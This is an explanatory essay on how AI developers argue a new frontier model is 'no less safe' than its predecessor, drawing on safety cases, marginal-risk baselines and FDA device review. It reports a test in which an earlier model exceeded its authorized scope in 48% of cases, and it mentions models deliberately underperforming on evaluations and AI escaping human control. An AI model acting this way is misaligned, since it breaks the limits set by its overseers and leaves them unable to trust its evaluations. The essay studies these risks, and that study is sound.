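# Comparative safety claims for AI models with capabilities their predecessors lacked

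## Comparative claims and new capabilities: the background

A comparative safety claim is a claim that a system is no less safe than another, usually its predecessor. Engineers and regulators have worked with such claims for decades in fields such as medicine and aviation, and AI developers now make them when they release new models. These claims are fairly easy to interpret when both systems do the same work, but harder when the new system can do something the old one could not, such as work alone for hours or break into a well-defended computer network. The old system has no record of the harm this ability might cause, so it is unclear what the new one has to match.

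The AI systems discussed here are frontier models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced systems. Because the most advanced systems keep improving, a model that met this definition in 2024 may no longer meet it by 2026.

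Before releasing such a model, a developer may write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method's formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and its later spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The scope states the conditions under which the argument holds, and the objectives state what counts as safe enough. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, and the evidence supports the arguments. Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the developer gives them convincing reasons to think otherwise.

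A comparison also needs a baseline, which is the system, process or state of the world that the new system is compared with. The previous model is an obvious choice, but developers use others. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) collects the policies of twelve AI companies, whose baselines differ. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. Both companies are assessing marginal risk, which is the risk a system adds to what already exists without it. Unlike a predecessor baseline, these baselines do not change with each release.

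### Absolute and comparative claims

An absolute safety claim is that a system's risk is below a stated level, regardless of the risk of any other system. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, a system's risk is unacceptable if its probability of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or more per year. Their example of a comparative objective is the common requirement among developers that driverless cars be at least as safe as a human driver.

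The absolute claim is that the new system's risk, N, is below the limit, L (N < L). The comparative claim is that N is no higher than the baseline's risk, B (N ≤ B). Tests on a sample cannot prove exact equality, so statisticians usually allow a small margin, d, and test whether N ≤ B + d. This is called non-inferiority testing.

Neither claim implies the other. With a limit of 10 harmful events per million uses, a new model with 8 satisfies the absolute claim but fails the comparative one if its predecessor had 5. A new model with 30 improves on a predecessor with 40 but has three times as many events as the limit allows. To infer an absolute claim from a comparative one, a developer needs the further premise that the baseline's risk plus the margin is below the limit.

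Developers often leave that premise unstated. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies and found that comparative claims frequently relied on a baseline without any account of whether anyone had established that it was safe.

The case study by Lee and colleagues makes both comparative and absolute claims. Two human reviewers normally score each bid for a government contract, and a pilot system replaced one of them with GPT-4o. No correct scores existed, so the team measured how consistent each pair of reviewers was on 200 synthetic bids. The human pairs had an inconsistency rate of 3.0% and the mixed pairs 2.8%, which satisfies the comparative test. The mixed pairs also met an absolute test, a ceiling of 5%. From these results the team argued that the new process was at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old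 one. The figures alone support a narrower conclusion about consistency, since two reviewers with the same bias would also agree.

Comparative claims about frontier models can be narrow in a similar way. In its *GPT-6 Astra* launch announcement, OpenAI reported results from a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its authorized scope. OpenAI said that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorized target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. This compares propensity, meaning how readily a model behaves in a given way when it has the chance, rather than whether it can. A model may misbehave less often than its predecessor and still be able to do more damage when it does, which is one reason "no less safe" can be read in several ways.

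### Why developers compare

Thorough testing takes substantial resources. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three common methods in its report *Frontier Capability Assessments*. In a threat simulation, testers might ask novices to carry out a harmless stand-in for the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and compare their success. The Forum calls these studies extremely resource intensive and doubts that developers could run one for every model. A bottleneck assessment tests for a specific skill that experts believe attackers lack. For a model near a level of concern, this takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the results need follow-up. A relative capability assessment compares the new model's test scores with those of an earlier model. It relies mostly on automated tests and takes days.

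The whole programme for a major release is larger still. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes a full suite of evaluations, specialist attempts to draw out dangerous cyber and biological abilities, and feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers deception, resistance to manipulation and how easily the model can be monitored, among many other subjects, and includes evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Apollo Research.

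The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that there is no agreed method for turning the results of a threat simulation into an estimate of real-world risk. A reassuring result may only mean that the simulation had too few participants or the wrong scenario.

An earlier model has a history of public use, which laboratory tests cannot provide. Developers can see which tasks people gave it, how they built it into their work and what went wrong. This history supports a continuity argument, an inference that a new model is probably safe because similar earlier models, built in similar ways, proved safe. In a typical example from Lee and colleagues, two earlier versions of a language model have run safely for over a year and the new version does at least as well on the same safety tests, so the developer infers that the new version is safe too.

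A model's safety record is weaker evidence about rarer harms. If a model has had a million independent uses without a certain kind of accident, the statistical "rule of three" gives 95% confidence only that the accident rate is below about three in a million. That limit may be more than adequate for minor errors but too high for catastrophes. It also applies only to uses like those in the record.

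### Relative capability assessments

For a relative capability assessment, a developer picks tests that track the abilities of concern, such as biology or software engineering, and gives them to the old and new models under the same conditions. The tests must be hard enough to distinguish the two models. The developer also has to rule out misleading scores, since a model may do well because the test questions were in its training data, or badly because it refused to answer or deliberately underperformed.

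According to the Frontier Model Forum, a developer can support a safety claim by comparing a new model with another model in either of two cases. The new model may be broadly less capable than one the developer has already judged safe without safeguards (measures such as filters, monitoring or restricted access that make harm less likely). Or it may be about as capable as a model that depends on particular safeguards, as long as it gets similar ones. OpenAI took a position close to this in December 2025, when its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* described the safety measures for GPT-5.2 as "largely the same" as those for its two predecessors.

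A developer can argue that a new model is safe because it is less capable than an older model already considered safe. This argument assumes that, other things being equal, a less capable model offers fewer ways to cause harm. Suppose a released model scores 60 on a set of biology tests, and its developer has good grounds to consider it safe without safeguards. A new model that scores 45 should then carry no more biological risk. If the new model scores 75, the argument does not apply. The new model may still be safe, since the old one may have been far from dangerous, but the old model's safety no longer sets an upper limit on the new one's risk.

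The developer's next step depends on how close the new model may be to a capability threshold, a preset level of ability at which the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that a modest improvement may need no deeper study when the model is far below the threshold, since even a large measurement error would not bring the estimate of its ability close. Near the threshold, a small rise in test scores could reflect a meaningful gain in dangerous ability. Many developers also decide in advance to run a fuller assessment after an improvement of a certain size or after a certain amount of time, however far the model is from the threshold.

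Developers have sometimes applied test results from a weaker version of a model to a stronger one. The blogger thezvi complained in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that OpenAI's safety document for o1 reported tests of a substantially weaker version than the one the company released. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* offers a more defensible example. It applied some findings from a near-final version to the finished model because the two shared the same base model and differed only by small increments of further training. That reasoning depends on the difference being small, so it would not hold for a large jump in ability.

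A low score can mislead too, if the new model has an ability that the tests do not cover. The Frontier Model Forum says that qualitatively new capabilities, such as computer use, may need a separate assessment even when the model looks less capable on traditional tests. Experts then have to judge whether the ability changes what an attacker could do. The Forum accepts that basic computer use may need no extra testing if it adds little to existing methods.

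### Comparison as a standard and comparison as evidence

A comparison between a new model and an older one can serve two purposes, which are easy to confuse. It can set the standard for how safe the new model must be, or it can provide evidence that the new model is safe. In a safety case, a comparative standard is one of the objectives, while comparative evidence supports the arguments. Buhl and colleagues note that, under regulation, the regulator typically sets the objectives and the developer chooses how to argue that the system meets them. Offering a comparison as evidence therefore doesn't entitle a developer to use the old model's risk as its target.

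Either use can occur without the other. In a relative capability assessment, the developer usually compares the new model with an earlier one to help show that risk is acceptable by an absolute standard. European railway rules similarly accept comparison with another system as one of three ways to show that a railway's risk is acceptable. A driverless-car company, on the other hand, may have to meet a comparative standard, such as matching human drivers. It can try to show that it does by counting its own cars' crashes and looking up the human crash rate, without arguing that its software resembles a human driver.

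Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, uses comparison with earlier models as evidence. Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment (a tendency to act against the developer's intentions) that it has failed to notice. One of its four supporting claims is that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes this unlikely. The other three concern experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training processes behind the current models, and tests of the models' alignment. One limitation Anthropic lists is that relevant abilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, which would most directly undercut the argument from earlier models.

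Feakins and colleagues argue more generally that safety cases for frontier AI rely too heavily on test results at the time of release. In their account, aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and a test flight without a crash is only one part of the argument. The same reasoning applies to continuity arguments. Two models with similar scores may have been trained very differently, so a developer that can show how both were built has a better case than one that can show only the scores.

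When a model has a capability its predecessor lacked, comparative evidence weakens at once, because the earlier model's record contains nothing about that capability. A comparative standard still applies, but it is necessary to work out what it now requires.

### Three sources of novelty

An unmatched capability is an ability of the new system that the baseline lacks, so the baseline has no record of risk from it. Whether a capability is unmatched depends on the baseline chosen. An ability new to one company's models may be familiar from a competitor's, in which case the Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers learn from how people have used it there. An unmatched capability may be harmless, but it matters for safety when it opens or widens a harm pathway, a sequence of events by which a system could cause or help cause a particular harm.

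Sometimes the new model can perform a kind of task that its predecessor could not. A model that only writes text can give a user bad advice about a bank transfer, but one that can operate a computer can make the transfer itself and pick the wrong account. Old chat records will not show how often it makes that mistake.

In other cases, a new model makes an old task practical by being more reliable. Small gains in reliability matter a lot in long tasks. If a task has 50 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish about 8% of its attempts. At 99% per step it finishes about 60%, and at 99.9% about 95%. A fall in price can have a similar effect. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* reports a score 15 percentage points above GPT-5.6 Terra's on a test of professional computer tasks, at about a third of the cost, and recommends the model for high-volume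 work such as copying invoice details into accounting software. Earlier models could also read invoices, but businesses had less reason to use them for thousands at a time. This kind of change is easy to overlook because a list of the two models' abilities would look the same. The blogger thezvi wrote in *GPT 5.5* that GPT-5.5's alignment seemed similar to its predecessors', but that its better performance as an agent, including in computer use, brought some small additional risk.

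New tools or permissions can also give a model a capability that its baseline lacks, even when the model has hardly changed. One of the sample safety claims in Lee and colleagues' paper is that a system cannot connect to external databases or the internet. If an operator gives that system a web browser without changing the model, the claim becomes false, and any evidence that depended on the system's isolation no longer applies. The baseline in such a case can be the same model with fewer permissions.

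## Five things "no less safe" can mean

Breaking each model's risk into parts helps show what an unmatched capability does to a comparison. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, described a risk analysis as answering three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answer is a list of scenarios, each with a probability and an amount of damage.

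A shorter list is enough for comparing AI models, with one entry per harm pathway. Each entry is the pathway's expected harm over a year, which an analyst calculates by multiplying each scenario's probability by its damage and adding up the results. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* sets out this calculation. A 1% chance of 200 units of damage adds 2 units to the entry. Let Bᵢ be the old model's expected harm on pathway i, and Nᵢ the new model's. If an unmatched capability opens a pathway, Bᵢ is zero and Nᵢ is positive.

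"No less safe" can then mean any of five things:

1. Pathway reading: no pathway is worse (Nᵢ ≤ Bᵢ for every i).
2. Total reading: the expected harm on all pathways together is no greater (ΣNᵢ ≤ ΣBᵢ).
3. Rate reading: the new model misbehaves no more often per task.
4. Protection reading: the new model meets the level of protection that its predecessor met, whatever its features.
5. Marginal reading: the new model adds no further risk to what people and existing tools already make possible.

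A zero in the old model's list can have several causes. A model with no way to reach a network cannot break into one, so its entry really is zero. If the model could do it but nobody has seen it happen, the entry is unknown and probably small. Or the list may omit the pathway because nobody thought of it. For that case, Kaplan and Garrick suggested adding an "other" category for all unlisted scenarios and giving it a probability. They pointed out that we always have some evidence about this category, because we know that none of its scenarios has happened yet. That evidence is weak when the capability behind the scenario is new. The examples below assume that the zero is real.

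### No pathway is worse

Here is an invented example with two pathways. Criminals use the old model to write phishing emails, but it cannot break into networks. The new model refuses more phishing requests but can break into networks. The third column shows the new model with monitoring that stops most break-ins.

| Expected harm per year (invented units) | Old model | New model | New model with safeguard |
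|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Network break-ins | 0 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 4.5 |

The new model passes the total reading because 7 is less than 10. It fails the pathway reading because 3 is more than 0. The safeguard cuts the harm from break-ins to 0.5, but the model still fails the pathway reading. If the developer had instead set a fixed cap of 1 on harm from break-ins, the new model would fail without the safeguard and pass with it.

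Better monitoring will not make the pathway reading workable. Kaplan and Garrick expressed risk as hazard divided by safeguards, so stronger safeguards can make a risk arbitrarily small but never zero. The developer would have to remove the hazard, for instance by denying the model any network access, which customers may be paying for. A percentage margin would not help, since 10% more than zero is still zero. A fixed margin of 1 unit would help, but the test for break-ins would then be N ≤ 1, which is effectively an absolute limit.

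The pathway reading also leaves some pairs of models unranked. In the example, the new model is worse on break-ins and the old model is worse on phishing, so neither is "no less safe" than the other, and a developer can't use this reading to choose between them. Longer lists of pathways make this more common. If there were ten pathways, each equally likely to get better or worse and independent of the others, one model would be better on all ten in only about one in 500 comparisons. The other pairs would be unranked. Real pathways are not independent, since better training can reduce many harms at once, but the new model still fails if it has even one capability that the old model lacked and that carries any risk.

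The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the list. Phishing and break-ins are both cyberattacks, and if they share one entry, the old model has 10 and the new one has 7, so the new model passes. Combining them removes the zero, although neither model has changed. Anyone who makes this kind of claim should therefore publish the list of pathways with the result.

### The total is no greater

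The total reading can rank any two models, and it counts new harm the same way even in a category where the older model caused none. Under this reading, adding three units of harm from break-ins is acceptable if harm from phishing falls by six.

Adding up different harms requires choosing weights, though. Phishing mostly costs people money, while a break-in at a hospital could kill people. Kaplan and Garrick treated such harms as separate dimensions of damage. Suppose that one unit of harm from break-ins counts as much as w units of harm from phishing. The new model's total is then 4 + 3w, and it passes only if w is 2 or less. A regulator who sets w at 3 gets a total of 13 and rejects the model, on the same data. With the safeguard in place, the total is 4 + 0.5w, and the model passes for any weight up to 12. A developer unsure of the right weights can at least report how much they would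 have to change to reverse the verdict.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how regulators replaced separate risk limits with a total. US rocket launches used to have a risk limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure. They now have one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The overall level barely changed, but the new rule allows trade-offs. A launch with a risk of 80 in a million from debris and 5 in a million from each of the others would fail the old rule and pass the new one.

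French transport law requires a new tram or metro to be, overall, at least as safe as existing ones, but it limits which risks can be traded against each other. STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), an industry guide from the state's technical service for ropeways and guided transport, explains the principle. An operator may make up for a structural weakness in one part of the system with a gain in another, if it can justify this. It may not make up for a higher risk of collective accidents, such as derailments and fires, by reducing individual accidents, such as trams hitting pedestrians. STRMTG's reasons are the severity of collective accidents and the public's aversion to them. An AI regulator could similarly let developers offset a higher risk of phishing with a lower risk of ordinary fraud, but not let them offset a higher risk of attacks that might shut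 down a power grid by reducing phishing.

Such a restriction makes sense because an expected total can hide a small chance of catastrophe. Koessler and colleagues report that the acceptable probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths varies across industries and countries from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion. The loosest of these limits amounts to 0.001 expected deaths a year. Suppose a new system raises the annual probability of such an accident from one in a million to one in a thousand. Expected deaths from such accidents rise to 1 a year. If the system also prevents one death a year from ordinary causes, its expected total is slightly lower than before, so it passes a test that compares only expected totals.

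Kaplan and Garrick objected to defining risk as "probability times consequence" because the definition equates a rare disaster with a frequent minor accident. They preferred a curve that shows the probability of exceeding each level of damage. Similarly, Koessler and colleagues found that safety regulators more often set fatality limits using several pairs of probability and severity than one expected value, and that many set separate limits for the death of one person and the death of many. A developer that uses the total reading can likewise test the worst outcomes separately.

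### Misbehaviour per task is no higher

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several quantitative senses of "risk", including the probability of an unwanted event and the event's expected harm. The total reading uses expected harm, while the rate reading uses the probability that the model misbehaves on a given task. The rate claim is often the easiest for a developer to support, because laboratory tests measure rates directly.

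A second invented example shows how much the two senses can differ. The old model carries out 1 million tasks a year and misbehaves in one of every 1,000, so there are 1,000 incidents. Each causes 0.01 units of harm, for a total of 10. The new model is more useful, so people give it 5 million tasks a year. It misbehaves in only one of every 10,000, so there are 500 incidents. But it has wider access and does more important work, so each incident causes 0.1 units of harm, for a total of 50.

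The rate of misbehaviour has fallen tenfold and the number of incidents has halved, but expected harm has risen fivefold because the new model performs five times as many tasks and each incident causes ten times as much harm. To keep total expected harm at 10, the new model would have to misbehave no more than once in 50,000 tasks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed the same combination in 2026.

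Greater use matters most for accidents. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, expect harms such as bad health advice to grow with the number of users. Similarly, in aviation, Koessler and colleagues cite a US limit of one in a billion per flight-hour on the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing. An airline that meets this limit and doubles its flying hours at the same failure rate still meets it, but can expect twice as many such failures.

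If the old model could not attempt a kind of task at all, its misbehaviour rate on that task is undefined rather than zero, because there are no tasks to divide by. A developer can avoid the problem by pooling all tasks into one overall rate, but the pooled rate may hide misbehaviour on the new kind of task. Suppose 1% of the new model's tasks involve operating a bank account, and it misbehaves in 1% of those. This adds only one incident per 10,000 tasks to the overall rate, which a small improvement in ordinary chat would cancel out.

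"Task" can also mean something different for each model. A task may be a one-minute answer for the old model and an eight-hour project for the new one. Equal rates per task are then weak evidence of equal safety, since the new model takes many more actions in each task and has more time to cause damage before anyone checks its work.

### The same level of protection

In the protection reading, the developer applies the level of safety required of the old model to everything the new model can do. If the old model had to keep expected harm from break-ins below 1, so does the new one. In the first example, the new model fails if its expected harm is 3 and passes if it is 0.5. The old model's score of zero doesn't affect the result, because the standard is the limit that model had to meet rather than its score.

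The developer has to write that level down in advance. An old model that cannot break into networks meets a cap of 1, 0.1 or 0.001, so nobody can work out the right cap afterwards from its record. Koessler and colleagues argue more generally that companies have strong incentives to decide in hindsight that a risk is acceptable, and that setting a limit beforehand makes this harder.

In STRMTG's 2022 guide, "equivalence" under the French principle means not falling below a safety objective set beforehand. An operator can show this by following recognised technical rules or by comparing its system with an existing one. When there is no reference system, as with an innovation, the operator must analyse the risks explicitly and show that the system meets the objective.

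A later guide, STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025), covers automated road transport and ties equivalence more closely to the safety of comparable existing systems. But the reference system must have run for at least two years with a good record, so matching an unsatisfactory one is not enough. Operators assess the dangers one by one. Where no comparable system exists, French law lets them establish the level of safety with a specific study.

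A developer that gives a more capable model the same safeguards as its predecessor may not maintain the same level of protection. A filter that blocks requests for phishing emails may have been all the old model needed, but it does not stop a new model from breaking into a network while carrying out an innocent request.

### Nothing added to existing risk

Marginal risk is measured against the world without the model, so the comparison no longer includes the predecessor or the zero in its list. The baseline is instead the harm the world already suffers on that pathway. For example, skilled criminals could break into networks long before any AI model could. Suppose that attackers who use the new model cause 3 units of harm a year, but would have caused 2 of those units anyway with other tools. The marginal risk is 1 unit a year. If nobody could have carried out the attacks without the model,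 it is 3.

AI researchers often cite *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) for this idea. The paper sets out six steps for assessing the misuse of open models, which anyone can download and run. The analyst describes the threat, the risk that exists without open models, and the defences already in place. The analyst then presents the evidence that open models add to the risk, estimates how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

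The method separates risks that a model duplicates from risks that it adds. A model that repeats biological facts from Wikipedia duplicates an existing risk. Open image models added one, because users could adapt them to produce sexual images of specific people without their consent. Existing defences also affect the result. Email filters can catch phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them, whereas large amounts of AI-generated child abuse material could overwhelm the police. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found six of the assessments incomplete. They stressed that this did not make the studies wrong, only insufficient on their own to show that open models had increased the risk.

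Williams and colleagues argue that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case for AI systems that replace an existing process whose accuracy is unknown. This advantage disappears when the baseline risk is zero, because the marginal risk then equals the absolute risk and is just as hard to estimate.

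The answer also depends on the baseline the analyst chooses. Williams and colleagues list four baselines AI companies might use: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's previous model and a competitor's model. Some companies use more than one. OpenAI's 2021 baseline applies to biological and chemical weapons, but according to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company measures AI's contribution to its own research against what its researchers could do in 2024.

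*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) makes a broader distinction between a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, and a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. Suppose break-ins caused 200 units of harm a year before modern AI, and competitors' models have raised this to 230. A new model that could have caused the same increase by itself may now add almost nothing, because attackers already have the other models. Its marginal risk is 30 units against the pre-AI baseline and close to zero against the post-AI baseline. Critics therefore fear that total risk could climb while each new model looks safe.

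The French transport principle is only a loose precedent for marginal risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) mentions GAMAB, a closely related rule from European transport, as an approach similar to marginal risk. But a full calculation of marginal risk would credit a new tram line with the road accidents it prevents when drivers leave their cars at home. STRMTG forbids operators to count those accidents, arguing that trams would then become less safe over time. It compares trams only with other trams, so the standard doesn't depend on how dangerous the roads are.

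### Existing risks and new ones

Koessler and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to decide when marginal risk is the right measure. They distinguished between AI that worsens an existing risk, such as cyberattacks, and AI that creates a new one, such as a system that escapes human control. For existing risks, they usually favoured limiting the increase that AI causes rather than the total risk. For example, a developer might state that its model must not raise the likelihood of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

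They add that the limit should express the increase in absolute terms. In their example, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Percentage increases become less informative as the baseline shrinks, and they are undefined when the baseline is zero.

For a new risk, the increase and the total are the same number, so the choice between them matters only for existing risks. Whether a risk counts as new depends on whether the comparison is with the developer's earlier models or with the risks already in the world. Breaking into hardened networks may be new for a developer's models, but it is an existing risk for the world, and Koessler and colleagues would usually apply a marginal limit to it. An AI system escaping human control is a new risk by either comparison. A model that can run thousands of break-ins at once without human help is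 harder to classify. It could count as a worse form of cybercrime or as a new risk, depending on how broadly the analyst defines cybercrime.

The 2024 paper left the choice of baseline open. It asked whether the baseline should include current AI systems and, if so, whether a company should count its own or only its competitors'. It also warned that counting models competitors are expected to release could let every company behave recklessly on the assumption that the others will. Because estimates of AI risk were still unreliable, the paper advised companies to use risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, and to base most decisions on those thresholds.

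Developers have since widely adopted marginal risk, and in 2026 Ziosi and colleagues listed developers' inconsistent baselines among the field's open problems. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the concept in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). It considers safety frameworks especially valuable where a model creates "heightened marginal risk" and is more than an equally effective substitute for existing tools.

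Williams and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2024 paper, have since shown that the type of risk matters as well as whether it is new. They consider a company that weakens its safeguards because a competitor has released an equally capable model with weaker ones. This might add little misuse risk, but only if attackers know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both. It does add accident risk, because more people are exposed to a poorly protected model. If two models each have a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control disaster, the combined chance is nearly 2%, and higher if the models can help each other. An existing risk can therefore grow with each release, even if each model is only as dangerous as the last.

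Limits on total risk have made slower progress. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) advises companies and regulators to set a stable level of tolerable risk before measuring marginal risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) likewise expects developers to define in their frameworks the maximum risk they will accept. But according to Ziosi and colleagues, developers still rely mostly on capability thresholds, which do not express risk as a likelihood and severity of harm.

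*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) tries to supply the missing numbers. The method breaks a harm pathway into measurable steps, from a model's capability to the eventual damage, and assigns an estimate to each. Developers can then compare the result with risk limits like those Koessler and colleagues proposed. The paper applies the method to cyberattacks, where analysts can check predictions against actual losses. If they predict ten times the usual damage and yearly losses do not change, some part of the estimate needs correcting. For a harm that has never occurred, there are no past losses to check against.

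## Medical devices: what happens when a device has no predecessor

Most new medical devices that need official review in the United States reach the market by comparison with an older device. Under this procedure, called 510(k), the manufacturer must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. Reviewers use a written test to decide whether the new device is too different from the predicate to compare, which is close to deciding whether it has a capability the predicate lacked.

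FDA's guidance *The 510(k) Program* (2014) describes the 510(k) standard as comparative. The alternative, premarket approval, requires an independent demonstration that the device is safe and effective, typically with a clinical trial. Few devices take that route. Shapiro (2014), in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, reported 44 premarket approvals in fiscal year 2013, compared with 2,895 clearances under 510(k).

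Under a 1976 law, the FDA sorts devices into three classes by how much control they need. Class I devices follow general rules, such as good manufacturing practice. Class II devices must also meet "special controls" written for their type, and class III devices usually need premarket approval. A new type of device starts in class III, however simple it is. A manufacturer can get a device into a lower class by showing that it is equivalent to a device in that class, called a predicate.

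### The steps of the test

FDA's reviewers work through a flowchart:

1. Is the predicate legally on the market?
2. Do the two devices have the same intended use?
3. Do they have the same technological characteristics? If so, they are equivalent and the review ends.
4. If not, do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? If so, the new device fails.
5. If not, are the manufacturer's test methods acceptable, and do the results show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate?

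FDA calls a question "different" if the new device's technology raises it, it did not arise for the predicate, and it involves a significant worry about whether the device is safe or works. A new feature therefore passes step 4 unless it carries a serious new risk. Good test results cannot prevent a failure at this step, because reviewers consider performance data only at step 5.

One of FDA's examples is a device that keeps a patient's airway open. The predicate goes into the throat through the mouth and pushes soft tissue aside. The new device sits on the outside of the jaw and neck and pulls the tissue forward with a vacuum. It is less invasive and might well be safer overall, but FDA would find it not equivalent because it exerts constant suction on nerves and blood vessels that the older device left alone.

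Step 4 resembles the pathway reading of "no less safe", since one new danger is enough for a device to fail, even if it is safer in other ways. Step 4 is more workable, though, because minor dangers do not count and a device that fails can still reach the market after a different kind of review.

Reviewers have more room for trade-offs at step 5. FDA's *Benefit-Risk Factors to Consider When Determining Substantial Equivalence in Premarket Notifications* (2018) explains that a device can be riskier than its predicate and still be equivalent if it brings more benefit. Manufacturers can make this argument only after the device passes step 4, so the argument covers only the kinds of danger that the predicate already raised.

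A new use, like a new technology, can rule out comparison with an earlier device. In one FDA example, the maker of a surgical device cleared for destroying heart tissue wants to sell it as a treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The technology is similar, but the treatment requires long lines of damage in a maze-like pattern, which raises the risk of blocking the heart's normal signals. FDA treats this as a new intended use and requires premarket approval. A change can count as a new intended use if it raises a concern that the predicate device did not, or could significantly worsen an existing one. Applied to AI, the second condition would cover a model that does an old task so much more reliably that the danger grows.

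### Added features and split predicates

A device with a new feature can sometimes still be compared with one that lacks it. FDA gives the example of a urinary catheter with a built-in thermometer. The device's purpose is still to drain urine, the thermometer does not change the catheter's risks, and the catheter does not make the thermometer less accurate. An ordinary catheter can therefore serve as the predicate if the manufacturer has integrated the parts properly.

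The example depends on the two parts not affecting each other. Giving a language model a web browser is different, because the browser changes the effects the model's mistakes can have. FDA applies a similar rule to devices, which cannot use the 510(k) route if an added feature brings new risks that make comparison with the predicate impossible.

FDA also forbids "split predicates", in which a manufacturer matches its device's intended use to one product and its technology to another product with a different use. The agency's example of an embryo-cutting device shows why the rule is needed. The predicate cuts mechanically, while the new device uses a laser, which raises the question of what heat does to an embryo. If split predicates were allowed, the manufacturer could cite the mechanical cutter for the use and, say, a skin laser for the technology. Both products might have excellent records,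 but neither record would include data on how heat affects an embryo.

Manufacturers may combine predicates that share an intended use. A new dialysis catheter, for instance, can take the design of its tip from one dialysis catheter and the design of its external part from another. Manufacturers may also cite a "reference device" with a different use, but only at step 5 and only to support their test methods. If a company puts a new coating on a knee implant, it can borrow the methods that another company used to test the same coating on a hip implant. The hip implant supplies evidence, but the predicate, which sets the standard, must still be another knee implant.

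### Routes for a device that fails

If a device fails 510(k) review for lack of data, the manufacturer may run more tests and submit a new 510(k). More comparative data will not help if the device fails because it has no predicate, has a new intended use or raises a different safety question. In that case, the manufacturer needs premarket approval or, for a device of low or moderate risk, a De Novo classification.

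The kidney-stone devices of the 1980s went through premarket approval. *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process* (Kessler and Phillips, 2010) describes an older instrument with steel jaws that a surgeon passed into the bladder to crush stones. The new machines broke up stones in the kidney with focused ultrasound from outside the body. FDA did not accept the two as equivalent and required clinical studies. After several years of public experience with the approved machines, FDA moved them to class II. Machines that used the same technology on gallstones were still in class III in 2010.

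Before De Novo classification was created in 1997, a low-risk device with no predicate could face the full approval process simply because it was new. At first, manufacturers had to fail a 510(k) review before applying for De Novo classification, but since 2012 they have been able to apply directly. FDA asks whether general and special controls can give "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective. FDA (2025) applied this test in its order on software that guides the capture of medical images, and concluded that the controls it had chosen were sufficient.

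This assessment is absolute in that no other device's risk sets the standard, but the law does not specify a maximum risk. FDA weighs the device's probable benefits against its probable harms, and somebody has to decide what result is good enough. Shapiro, a lawyer who defends the 510(k) route, sees this as a major weakness of absolute review. Manufacturers and reviewers often spend much of the premarket approval process agreeing on what the tests must show, and the problem is worst for the first device of its kind.

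### IDx-DR

In April 2018, the FDA used De Novo classification to authorise IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause blindness. A clinic worker photographs the patient's eyes and sends the images to a server. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*, the software then either tells the doctor to refer the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months.

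IDx-DR was the first authorised device to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. A retinal camera only takes the picture, and a clinician who reads it may notice a case that a computer has missed. If IDx-DR misses a case, a patient could be sent home for a year with a treatable disease. No device on the market had a record of that kind of error, so IDx-DR had no suitable predicate.

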